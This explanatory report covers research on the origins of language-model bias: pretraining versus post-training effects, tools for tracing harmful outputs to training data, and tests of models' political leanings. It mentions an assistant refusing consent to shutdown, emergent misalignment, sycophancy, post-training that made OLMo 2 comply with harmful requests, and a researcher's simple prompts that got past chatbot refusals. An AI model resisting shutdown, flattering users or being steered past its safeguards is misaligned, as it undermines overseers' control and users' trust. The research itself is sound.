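even if its developers never used that corpus. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that a particular dataset shaped the model.

Correlation also doesn't measure how strong the stances are. If post-training doubled the strength of every stance, the correlation with the data would stay the same. Base models had weaker and less consistent stances than chat models, so post-training could still have a large effect.

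The labels are uncertain too. On a test set of news articles, the classifiers correctly labelled 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones, so they may have understated how far left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones. They also gave 14% of neutral articles a political label. Most web pages are easier to classify as non-political than news articles are, but about 95% of the pretraining documents were neutral, so even a low error rate could account for many of those labelled political. The researchers also counted news articles in three of the pretraining datasets by the known leaning of the outlet, without using a classifier, and again found more from the left.

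They describe the link between data and stances as an association. They did not test whether the data causes the stances by retraining a model on text with a different political balance.

### Preferences between countries

In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) came to the opposite conclusion about geopolitical bias. They compared the base and chat versions of seven models with roughly 7 to 9 billion weights. Each model read about invented disputes between two real countries and chose which country had acted more justifiably. In one dispute, a country shot down a military aircraft that had entered its airspace. The researchers swapped the countries' roles and the order of the answers so that a tendency to choose the first answer or side with the defender would cancel out.

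The paper measures preferences in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of choosing China divided by the probability of choosing the other country. A score of 0 is neutral, and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour. With English prompts, the base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, which was not significantly different from neutral, and the chat version scored +2.91. The abstract calls this an 18-fold shift in odds, but 18 to 1 is the chat model's final odds (e^2.91). The shift from −0.15 to +2.91 is 3.06, which multiplies the odds by e^3.06, or about 21.

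None of the other Chinese models ended up clearly favouring China. Baichuan 2 moved from −0.25 to +0.17 and GLM 4 from −1.47 to −0.10, while Yi 1.5 moved slightly against China, from −0.47 to −0.72. All three Western models also moved against China, by 0.72 to 2.04.

Six of the seven models therefore moved in the direction the researchers associated with the developer's country or region. With so few models, this could be luck, since seven coin tosses split at least that unevenly one time in eight. A test that also accounted for the size of the shifts gave a p-value of 0.032. However, a model can move against China without favouring its developer's own country. The French model Mistral scored −1.46 on France when prompted in English and +0.45 when prompted in French.

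The preference does not seem to depend only on facts about real countries. When Bladon and Bent replaced the country names with invented ones, Qwen rated Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" highest and English-sounding "Bretherland" lowest. But the size of the preference depended heavily on the format. When Qwen had to explain its reasoning before choosing, it picked China only about 52% of the time, and its log-odds when it chose fell to +0.84.

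The comparison also can't show which part of post-training caused the shifts or whether any developer intended them. Training for harmlessness, for example, could have changed preferences between countries as a side effect.

### "We" and "they"

Post-training can also weaken a bias. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (*Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, 2024) had 77 models write sentences beginning "We are" or "They are", then used a classifier to label each sentence positive, neutral or negative. Fifty-six of the models, mostly base models, simply continued the two words. Their "we" sentences had 93% higher odds of being positive than their "they" sentences, and the "they" sentences had 115% higher odds of being negative. In human text from four pretraining corpora, the figures were 68% and 70%.

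Chat models generally showed less of this bias. In three families with matching base and instruction-tuned versions, the tuned models were less negative about "them" but not significantly less positive about "us". Models trained on human preferences tended to score lower on both measures than their base versions.

The preference-trained models took a slightly different test, however. Many chat models cannot sensibly continue a prompt of only two words, so the researchers gave them a random sentence from the web and asked for a new sentence beginning "We are" or "They are". In a few models that could handle both kinds of prompt, changing the prompt alone sometimes raised scores and sometimes lowered them. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore come from the prompt.

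Hu and colleagues also tested the effect of later training by fine-tuning 12 small models on tweets by American Republicans and Democrats. The extra odds of a positive sentence about "us" rose from 86% to 361%, and those of a negative sentence about "them" from 83% to 550%. When the researchers removed positive sentences about "us" and negative ones about "them" from the tweets, GPT-2's biases ended up close to or below their original levels. In this experiment, further training on ordinary text increased the bias by an amount that depended on what the text contained.

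### Why the results differ

One possible explanation is that pretraining and post-training affect different kinds of bias. Yahia and colleagues found that stereotyped associations between words changed little after pretraining. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) likewise found that where Olmo 3 encodes social bias barely changed across eight post-training checkpoints. Decisions, such as which country to side with, seem easier to change. But this explanation doesn't account for all the results, because the contrast between "we" and "they" is also an association in text, yet tuning weakened at least its hostile side.

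The type of measurement explains more. Correlations and groupings compare patterns, which can stay the same while every bias grows stronger. Even among finished chat models, results can depend on what is measured. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) found that the developer's country predicted models' stated positions on disputes between the United States and China, whereas *PowerBench* (2026) found no such link in the requests that models refused.

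The effect of post-training also depends on whether developers train against a bias. They have good reason to stop a chatbot insulting groups, which fits the lower hostility that Hu and colleagues found. But few would deliberately teach a model the certainty effect, so deliberate training explains decreases in bias better than increases. Developers disclose too little about their post-training to tell whether they deliberately shaped models' geopolitical preferences.

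#### Can base models answer the questions?

The most serious difficulty is that a base model may look unbiased because it can't follow the test's instructions. In the 2023 study by Itzhak and colleagues, base GPT-3 nearly always chose the last option in one set of questions, regardless of the options' content. In *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), the 27-billion-parameter base version of Gemma 3 answered only 19 of 120 questions. That paper also found that base models had less systematic bias than their post-trained versions but gave more variable answers.

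A base model that seems to lack a bias can show it after seeing a few examples. When Itzhak and colleagues first showed base Mistral some unrelated choices, such as one between a white and a black shirt, its certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, close to the tuned version's original score of 0.29. The bias, or at least the capacity for it, was apparently present before instruction tuning. However, the other base models they tested this way stayed near zero.

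In the geopolitical study, six of the seven base models gave the two permitted answers at least 99% of their probability, while Mistral gave them only 0.04%. But a model that guesses between two valid answers will also appear neutral. To exclude meaningless answers, Bladon and Bent kept only scenarios in which models reversed their choice in at least 70% of model-language combinations when asked who had acted *less* justifiably. Half of these combinations involved base models, so a scenario would still pass, with 75% reversals, if every chat model reversed its choice and every base model guessed. Bladon and Bent accept that their base models may have preferences the test did not detect.

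Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, largely avoided this problem. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably C, and counted only questions that the model answered correctly without the cue. The cue led the base version of OLMo 2 to the wrong answer in 5.3% of these cases, compared with 57.7% after training on example answers. The base model could answer the questions, so its resistance to the cue was not just a failure to follow the format.

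The researchers also searched the base models' internal values for a hidden tendency to follow the cues. In four of five families they found only a weak trace of it, which was clearest when the cue was an explicit suggestion from the user. For this kind of bias, post-training does seem to create most of the effect, perhaps because it teaches models to make more use of whatever is in the prompt.

In the fifth family, Qwen 2.5, the base model followed misleading cues 5,580 times, compared with about 3,680 for the chat version. The same family's base model was neutral about China, so a model can have one bias before post-training and show no sign of another.

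Gupta and colleagues suggest a reason for the exception. Qwen's developers used earlier chat models to filter the pretraining data and write some of it, so the base model may have picked up habits those chat models learned in post-training. Bladon and Bent suspected something similar of GLM 4, whose supposed base model behaved unlike the other six. The sample instructions in Olmo 3's midtraining could have a similar effect. Comparing a base model with its chat version therefore doesn't cleanly separate the effect of human writing from that of assistant training.

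Bladon and Bent recommend repeating their test on a model such as OLMo, whose developers release checkpoints from each stage of training. This would show when the preference first becomes measurable. To find out whether it was there earlier, researchers would also need to check that the base model understood the task, using questions in the same format with known answers.

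## How can a harmful output be traced to its cause?

The most reliable way to trace a harmful output is to remove the suspected cause, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour goes away. Retraining is expensive, so researchers usually look for likely causes first. They can search the training text for matching passages, estimate mathematically how much individual examples influenced the output, or compare checkpoints from different stages of training. These are listed from weakest to strongest evidence, but none proves on its own that particular data caused the output.

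### Searching the training text

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that finds word-for-word matches between a model's answer and its training data. The training data for the 32-billion-weight OLMo 2 chat model contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. To make the search fast, the developers sort every position in the corpus in advance by the text that follows it, like entries in a dictionary. The software finds where a phrase would belong in this order and compares it with the two neighbouring entries, one of which must contain the longest match. It keeps the longest and most unusual matches and shows up to ten documents for each. Tracing an answer of average length takes about 4.5 seconds.

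For example, when the model linked Seattle's Space Needle to the 1962 World's Fair, the tool found the same words on several web pages. Liu and colleagues warn against treating such pages as causes of the output. The model might have learned the fact from a differently worded page, and a common phrase can appear in thousands of documents that each had little effect.

Exact matching can also miss the true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did well on very short pieces of code but poorly on longer ones with renamed variables, because each new name interrupts the match. A search can show that a harmful passage was in the corpus, but not that the model would have behaved differently without it.

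### Estimating the influence of one example

Influence functions, a technique from 1970s statistics, estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. The influence of an example z on a behaviour f is

influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

- f is the behaviour expressed as a number, such as the log-probability of a harmful answer. Its gradient, ∇f, is the direction in which small changes to the weights raise f fastest.
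- L(z) is the model's loss on the example, and ∇L(z) is the direction that raises this loss fastest. Training moves the weights the opposite way, hence the minus sign.
- H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average loss curves around the trained weights. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks the estimated movement in directions where the training data hold the weights firmly in place.

With N training examples, adding another copy of z should change f by about influence/N, and removing z should change it by about −influence/N.

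The mean of 1, 2 and 9 makes a simple test. We can treat the mean as a model with a single weight, θ, whose loss on a number x is ½(x − θ)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, so training gives θ = 4. Let f be θ itself, so that ∇f = 1. The curvature H is also 1, and the gradient of the loss on 9 is 4 − 9 = −5. The influence of 9 is therefore 5, and removing it should shift the mean by

−5/3 = −1.67.

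But the mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5, so the true shift is −2.5.

The estimate falls short because it assumes that the mean keeps falling at its initial rate of 1.67 per unit of weight removed from 9. As 9 loses weight, the other two numbers make up more of the total weight, and the rate rises to 3.75 just before 9 is removed completely.

Statisticians correct for this with leverage, h, which here is the share of the total curvature that one example supplies, or one third for each of the three numbers. Dividing the estimate by 1 − h gives −1.67/(2/3) = −2.5, the right answer. With a thousand numbers, the correction would be only 0.1%. The approximation therefore works well for an example that is one of many like it, but badly for one that largely determines some part of the model by itself.

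Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, tested a correction of this kind on simple classifiers of images, sounds and text. The ordinary method usually underestimated the effect of removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training data, while the corrected estimates were close to the changes measured after retraining. In one test, they added a photograph of a car labelled "truck" to the training data. The ordinary method underestimated the effect of removing it, so someone using that method to look for sabotaged data could overlook such an image.

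### Scaling the estimate to language models

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights, or about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries for a model with 52 billion weights. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) made the calculation possible at this size with an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller tables. To save more computing time, the researchers left out the attention layers and searched only part of the pretraining data, though most experiments still covered at least 10 million passages.

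Researchers investigated an answer in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential training passages only shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing". For a model with 52 billion weights, the most influential passage was a science-fiction scene in which a computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and another described a man struggling to survive in a desert. This suggests that the larger model drew on stories with a similar theme, although the answer came from an even bigger, fine-tuned model that the researchers did not analyse.

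Developers stop training a language model before it reaches its lowest possible loss, so the formula doesn't strictly apply. Grosse and colleagues instead estimated how the finished model would change if training gave an example extra weight but kept the model close to its current behaviour. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) also treats influence as a response to extra weight, rather than a direct prediction of how the model would behave if retrained without the example.

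### How accurate are the estimates?

In early tests reported in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings. They blamed errors in approximating the Hessian and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged. Their more basic objection was that a change in a model's weights does not necessarily produce a corresponding change in its behaviour.

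More recent methods can answer a narrower question very accurately. *MAGIC* (2025) describes a method that almost perfectly predicts how one specific model would have behaved if its developers had repeated the same training run without certain examples. It calculates how each example affects the result through the entire training process. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), one such calculation covers every possible set of removed examples and takes about as much compute as training the model. But each behaviour needs its own calculation, and developers have to be able to reproduce the run.

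Predicting what would happen on average over different random seeds is harder. In an experiment with a small network, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) found that changing the seed mattered much more than removing one example, so the effect of the removal could be measured only by averaging over many runs. Checking estimates for 50 examples this way in *LoRIF* (2026) required training a small GPT-2 model 2,550 times.

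Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, avoided this problem by removing whole categories of text. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or supported a particular fact. For the patterns and facts that a model learned only from the full text, they checked whether influence functions pointed to the removed sentences. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked training sentences contained the pattern. For facts, the best result was 35% with one corpus and 26% with Wikipedia.

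Many of the other top-ranked sentences were still relevant. A sentence such as "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". With the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France. Influence functions therefore tend to find related text, but anyone who assumes that the top result taught the model the fact will usually be wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that such errors could lead to unwarranted blame.

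Tracing an output to its cause is harder when many training documents contain the same information. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents each fact came from. When a fact appeared in only one document, a method called TRAK found that document about 90% of the time. When a fact appeared in 50 differently worded documents, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them. The rate for another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%.

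The usual training loss is one reason tracing can miss a document that taught the model a fact. If the model predicts a token with probability p, the gradient for that token contains the factor 1 − p. Once the model has learned the fact so well that p is 0.99, the factor is only 0.01, so the document can appear to have almost no influence. Yu and colleagues switched to a loss without this factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. With both changes, the share of correct documents they found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points.

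Keyword search also worked well in that experiment, because the invented facts had distinctive names. In *DATE-LM* (2025), influence-type methods did better than keyword search after the researchers altered the data so that shared words no longer identified the source. Harmful behaviour is closer to this second case, since a model that recommends robbing a bank may have learned to do so from bad advice about cars.

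### Comparing checkpoints

If a behaviour is absent at one checkpoint and present at the next, something in the training between them must have brought it out. This is stronger evidence than a high influence score because researchers observe the change directly. For example, Sun, Conmy and Engels found in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* that safety-related values in the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 Instruct became stronger during training on example answers and weaker during preference training. They could predict fairly well from the data alone how the values would change during preference training (a rank correlation of 0.74).

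In *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), published by the AI interpretability company Goodfire, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri gave OLMo 2 harmful requests with a formatting instruction attached, such as a request for a message spreading lies about a competitor in no more than 50 words. The checkpoint from before preference training generally refused these requests, but the one from afterwards often complied. Both refused when the formatting instruction was removed. The cause therefore had to be somewhere in preference training, which used 378,000 pairs of answers.

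To narrow this down, Xiao and Aranguri recorded the network's internal values for a refusing and a complying answer to each of 150 requests. They used the average difference between the two as a direction representing the change in behaviour. They then calculated the same difference between the preferred and rejected answers in every training pair, and ranked the pairs by how closely they matched that direction. In the top-ranked pairs, the request was typically harmful or sexually explicit, and the preferred answer complied while the rejected one refused.

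### Does removing the flagged data change the behaviour?

In several experiments from 2026, removing the flagged data and retraining changed the behaviour, but usually only weakened it. Xiao and Aranguri removed the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8% of the data, and repeated the preference training, which reduced harmful compliance by 63%. When they kept these pairs but swapped the preferred and rejected answers, it fell by 78%, which suggests that many of the labels were the wrong way round. Twenty AI models had written the answers, and removing the data from the four worst reduced harmful compliance by 84%. The ranking cost about $30 in computing time, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for an AI judge, both of which flagged less useful data.

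This method builds on persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a network's internal values that corresponds to a character trait, such as "evil" or sycophancy. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers can extract one automatically from a plain description of the trait. To check data before training, they measure how far the internal values for each example answer lie along the vector, then subtract the same measurement for the model's own answer to the question. If the example scores 5 for "evil" and the model's own answer scores 1, the difference of 4 suggests that training on the example would make the model more evil. If both score 5, the model would already answer that way, so training on the example would change it little.

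*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) tested persona vectors on datasets in which half the examples were harmless and half contained bad medical advice, insecure code, extreme opinions or mistakes in mathematics. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining generally made the models much less evil. Persona vectors worked well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with medical advice. They were less reliable for the mathematical mistakes, where a faster version that skips the comparison with the model's own answer sometimes failed completely.

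The researchers got the best results by combining the two approaches, using a persona vector as the behaviour f in the influence formula. Incidental details in an answer can skew the results of an ordinary influence function. For an answer about violent revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy, it returned training data about tax relief and food, whereas the combined method returned data about crime and conspiracy theories. But the combined method took about 20 minutes for 1,000 examples, compared with one minute for the fastest method.

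Kowal and colleagues also tried the methods on a real collection of human-written conversations. Training on all of it raised a model's evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of conversations that the fastest method ranked safest resulted in a score of 0.8, and the model followed instructions just as well as after training on the full set.

Removing training examples has less effect when every example is harmful. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo 3 on 5,900 pieces of bad advice. They then retrained it 12 times, with different random seeds, for each set of examples they removed. The table shows how often the models trained on bad career advice gave misaligned answers to other questions.

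| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| 20%, chosen at random | about 45% |
| The most influential 20% | about 40% |
| The least influential 20% | almost 55% |

The influence scores were informative, because removing the same number of examples could lower or raise misalignment depending on which ones the scores selected. But deleting the worst-scoring fifth of the data would still leave a badly misaligned model. Removing the examples that a safety classifier rated most harmful made no significant difference, so the advice that looked worst was not the most influential. The most influential examples also varied between models, and filtering worked best with scores from the same model. Calling a document harmful without specifying the model is therefore misleading.

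### Why a cause can stay hidden

Many training examples may each contribute a little to an answer, so for most answers there may be no single document to find. In Grosse and colleagues' model with 22 billion weights, the most influential 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the answer. An influence of 1 would mean that adding a second copy of a passage made the answer about 2.7 times as likely. No passage reached that level for any of the eight answers whose scores they plotted, and scores above 0.1 were rare.

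A harmful output may also have several causes, each sufficient on its own. If any one of three datasets would make a model flatter its users, removing them one at a time would change nothing, and this test would miss all three. Removing them together would end the flattery. Paulo and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in their dataset of bad advice, where a random 5% of the examples, or about 295, caused as much misalignment as the full set. In the Wikipedia experiment by Sindlinger and colleagues, the model trained on the full corpus had learned roughly 660 of the facts that the corpus supported. Retraining without the supporting sentences eliminated only 261 of them, perhaps because the model could work out or guess the rest from other text.

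Broad habits may be harder still to remove. Ordinary coding examples may be enough to train a model to act as an assistant. If so, and if the assistant it learned to imitate in pretraining already tends to validate people's feelings, deleting every example that validates feelings will achieve little. The successes above mostly involved narrow behaviours with a recognisable set of bad examples. According to *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), real corpora have no labels showing which examples caused a behaviour, so researchers usually test these methods on bad examples they planted themselves.

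Reinforcement learning has no fixed dataset to search, because each update changes the answers that the model writes and learns from next. Removing one task early in the run would therefore change the later training material. The reward and the tasks are better places to look for the cause, and investigators need records of the model's answers and their scores, like those OpenAI used to trace ChatGPT's references to goblins. Even complete records may not reveal the cause to someone reading them, as with subliminal learning.

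Outsiders usually have no access to the training data. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) traced misaligned personas to stories about villains and domination. However, it had to search a public corpus as a stand-in because the developers had not disclosed their models' training data, so the stories are plausible but unconfirmed sources.

Investigators can go much further with open models. The Allen Institute (Ai2, 2026) describes how Goodfire used Olmo 3's published training materials to find unexpected changes in behaviour. Hardly anyone would have thought to test for one of them, a greater willingness to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, killing the fish.

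### A checklist for investigators

The first step is to repeat the request perhaps 100 times with the same model version and settings, because a single bad answer may be a rare result of random sampling. Investigators can then change one thing at a time, starting with whatever is easiest, and compare how often the behaviour appears.

| Suspected cause | Test | Evidence for this cause | What could mislead |
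|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Remove the system prompt, saved memories and earlier messages, one at a time | The behaviour becomes much rarer without one of them | The prompt may only bring out a tendency already in the weights |
| Retrieval | Turn off search and other tools, then supply the same question with harmless documents | The behaviour appears only with certain documents | Search results can change between attempts |
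| Post-training | Compare the base model with checkpoints after example answers, preference training and reinforcement learning | The behaviour first appears, or grows sharply, after one stage | The base model may fail to understand the question |
| Pretraining | Give the base model a few unrelated examples of the format, then test it and its earlier checkpoints | The behaviour is present before post-training | Developers may have mixed chatbot answers into the pretraining text |

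If the evidence points to post-training or pretraining, investigators should next rank the data or rewards from that stage by how likely they are to have caused the output, remove the most likely causes and retrain with several seeds. They should also retrain after removing the same amount of randomly chosen data, since training on less data can change behaviour by itself. For pretraining, they may have to use a smaller model, which might not learn the same behaviour.

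Tests can identify more than one cause. OLMo 2's harmful compliance depended on both the preference training and the formatting instruction in the prompt, so removing either would have restored most of the refusals. Investigators then have to choose which cause to fix. In this case, a lasting fix would have to change the training, because users can always type the formatting instruction again.

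## Do models carry their developers' ideology?

Models from different developers differ politically, and some of the differences fit the companies' reputations. There is much less evidence that the developers' own views caused the differences. Researchers can show that models differ just by asking them the same questions. Showing that the differences match the developers' views also requires measuring those views, which researchers rarely do. To show that the views were the cause, they would have to find the decision through which a view reached the model, such as an instruction to raters or a line in a system prompt, and check what happens without it.

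With only a few developers, a match between models' politics and their owners' politics is weak evidence that the owners influenced the models. Suppose one company's owner supports Republicans and another's supports Democrats, and their models lean in opposite directions for reasons unrelated to the owners. There is still a 50% chance that both models match their owners.

### What 19 models wrote about political figures

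Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, compared 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. They asked each model to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, with prompts as simple as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." They chose this method over political questionnaires because models' answers to those depend heavily on the wording. The same model then rated each description in a new conversation, judging what its writer probably thought of the person on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". They did this in each of the six official UN languages that the model supported.

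The researchers also tagged each person with political positions, such as support for or opposition to the European Union, and averaged each model's ratings of the people with each of the 61 tags. More than half of the variation in these averages (54.7%) lay along a single line, which ran roughly from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. Another 11.3% lay along a second line, which separated criticism of China from support for free markets and a world with several centres of power.

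Ratings varied with both the developer's region and the language of the prompt. American models prompted in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human-rights activists much more favourably than Chinese models prompted in Chinese did. The Chinese models mostly rated Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favourably. However, this comparison changes the developer's country and the language together, and the differences between regions generally resembled those between the regions' main languages.

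Among the American models, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were furthest apart. Gemini was more favourable to people associated with inclusion, equality and sustainability, and Grok to those associated with national sovereignty, central authority and economic self-reliance. Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, a report on the study's publication in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, takes this contrast as a sign that corporate culture shapes models. But Buyl and colleagues also found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were similar to Grok, and Meta's to Gemini. Even if Elon Musk's politics explained Grok's position, they would not explain why OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were close to it.

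Alibaba's Qwen was relatively favourable to the United States and Europe, and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan to China and Russia. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu designs its model for Chinese customers, while Alibaba may want to do well in international rankings. Two companies whose staff held identical political views could still make different models for commercial reasons like these.

One result suggests that later training by a new developer can change a model's political position. Silma, a Saudi model built on Google's open model Gemma, was near the conservative-nationalist extreme, far from Gemini. This isn't a clean before-and-after comparison, because Gemma and Gemini are different models and Silma supports fewer languages.

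The ratings are also uncertain because each model judged its own descriptions. A model that treats "controversial" as an insult would give a lower rating than one that treats it as a neutral fact, even if both had written the same text. The researchers adjusted for models that gave higher ratings overall, but this doesn't correct for a model that interprets descriptions of a particular group, such as environmentalists, differently from other models. Having one judge rate every description would show how much this matters.

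The study's evidence does not fully support its title. Buyl and colleagues compared the models with popular beliefs about their creators, not with a survey of the creators' views. They also say they did not try to identify causes, because most developers disclose too little about how they make their models.

The ranking of companies can also change with the measurement. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of how Americans perceive AI models' political answers. Both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant. People considered OpenAI's models the most left-leaning, followed by xAI's, while Google's were close to neutral. Buyl and colleagues had placed Google and xAI in the opposite order. Both results could be right, since describing world leaders is a different task from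 answering questions about American policy. Whether models appear to match their owners' politics can therefore depend on the test.

### Forced to pick a candidate

A test from October 2026 found a much sharper contrast. The research group Convovo, working with Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and state governorships. The researchers asked about each race three times and told the models to give one name and not to hedge. The models had web search but no list of candidates. The researchers used the companies' APIs, which programmers use to build models into their own products.

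Convovo published its results and the individual answers in *Ask a Model to Take a Side*. The figures below come from the counts that 林 (2026) worked out from that data in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, a Taiwanese news article.

| Response | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Chose the Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |
| Other | 13 | 24 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

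The figure in the headline of IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) excludes refusals. Among answers that named a candidate from one of the two main parties, Grok chose Republicans 92% of the time and GPT chose Democrats 97% of the time. Among all answers, the figures are 66% and 75%. The difference between the models is large on both measures. A model that favoured incumbents, experienced candidates or likely winners would have picked many candidates from both parties.

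The result fits Musk's politics. According to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026), he has spent more than $445 million supporting Republicans. The match is less clear for OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, long donated to Democrats but has supported more Republicans in recent years.

OpenAI objected that the test does not represent what people experience in ChatGPT, which it designs to be objective by default. The ChatGPT and Grok apps did refuse to answer Convovo's question. Parikh replied that he could get round the refusals with simple prompts, and that the apps then gave recommendations similar to the API's.

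*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a study from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), mostly supports OpenAI on this point. The researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states just before the November midterms. Each user asked the same election questions in their own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Tameez (2026) reported for Nieman Lab that two AI judges found an outright endorsement in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

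Someone asking ChatGPT how to vote is therefore unlikely to get the kind of answer Convovo got. But an answer can favour a candidate without endorsing them, by mentioning some facts and leaving out others. The API also matters because other companies' products use it and may not include the same safeguards.

### Is the preference in the weights or the search results?

Convovo also tested the models on 30 races without web search. GPT still chose 24 Democrats and one Republican, and refused five times. Grok refused 27 times and chose a Democrat in the other three races. Parikh concluded that GPT's choices come largely from its weights, while Grok's depend mainly on what it searches for and which sources it finds.

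This is good evidence about GPT, because search results cannot explain a preference that appears without them. The Grok results show that search affects whether the model answers, but they are weak evidence of which party it would favour without search. Three answers are too few to establish a preference for Democrats, since three coin tosses all come up heads one time in eight.

A larger test without search had the same problem. When the researchers listed the candidates and their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. As 林 points out, this test changed both the access to search and the information in the question, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either.

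Grok's search results also depend partly on the model itself, because it writes its own queries. Begeek reports that Grok tended to look up immigration, taxes, energy and crime, while GPT more often looked up health care and abortion. GPT sometimes searched for the Democrat but not the Republican. Grok cited a conservative Christian voting guide in 39% of its answers, the website of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23%, and Musk's social network X in 41%. GPT relied mostly on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit.

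These habits could come from the weights, from how each company's search tool ranks pages, or from hidden instructions. Every request to Grok included about 1,240 tokens that the researchers had not written and could not read or remove. IBTimes UK reports that GPT relied on outlets that have content partnerships with OpenAI, so business arrangements may matter too.

Researchers could help separate these causes by saving the pages that each model found, then giving GPT's pages to Grok and Grok's pages to GPT with search switched off. If the models' choices of party changed with the pages, retrieval would be the main cause, but if each model kept its original choice, the cause would be in the weights or the hidden text. Even then, researchers would need to find out why each model had searched for those pages.

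In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) traced what five models searched for and cited when voters asked about that year's Senate races, and found that Grok used the *New York Times* heavily. This complicates the idea that Grok recommends conservatives because it reads conservative sources. But a request to name one candidate may lead to different searches from an ordinary question about a race.

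A model can also cite a partisan source without sharing its political bias. Ian Duncan and Kevin Schaul of the *Washington Post* investigated the Ballot Brief, an AI-generated website that one man set up to influence chatbots' answers about the election. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes their findings that ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its election answers and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Claude at first used voter guides from non-profit organisations, but often linked to the Ballot Brief in a second round of tests. The site's owner could reach these companies' users by publishing pages that their search tools would pick up, whether or not the companies agreed with him.

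### Who supplies the text

Governments publish on a much larger scale. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, a large collection of web text for training language models, and found 118 million state media articles in 114 languages. Some came from broadcasters with editorial independence, such as the BBC, and others from government-controlled outlets, such as Russia's RT.

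In English, controlled outlets' share of state-media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. State media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all English pages, so controlled outlets' share of all English pages rose only slightly, from 0.14% (0.36% × 0.39) to 0.18% (0.19% × 0.93). Much of the recent jump in their share of state-media pages came from independent publishers blocking the software that collects web pages. These figures use the 2025 classification for every year, which counts the US government's foreign broadcasters, such as Voice of America, as controlled. With the 2022 labels, controlled outlets' share of state-media pages rises from 33% to 82%.

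State media make up much more of the text in some smaller languages. They account for 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, and controlled outlets alone for about 10%. The share for Chinese is only 0.2%, but that count covers only the outlets' own websites and misses copies of their articles elsewhere.

Li and colleagues describe an experiment by Waight and colleagues (2026), who found text coordinated by the Chinese state in multilingual training data. When they continued a model's pretraining on this text, the model became more favourable to the Chinese government. Because the researchers changed the data themselves, this is direct evidence that such text can cause the shift. It doesn't show how much the text affects any commercial model, which has also learned from vast amounts of other material.

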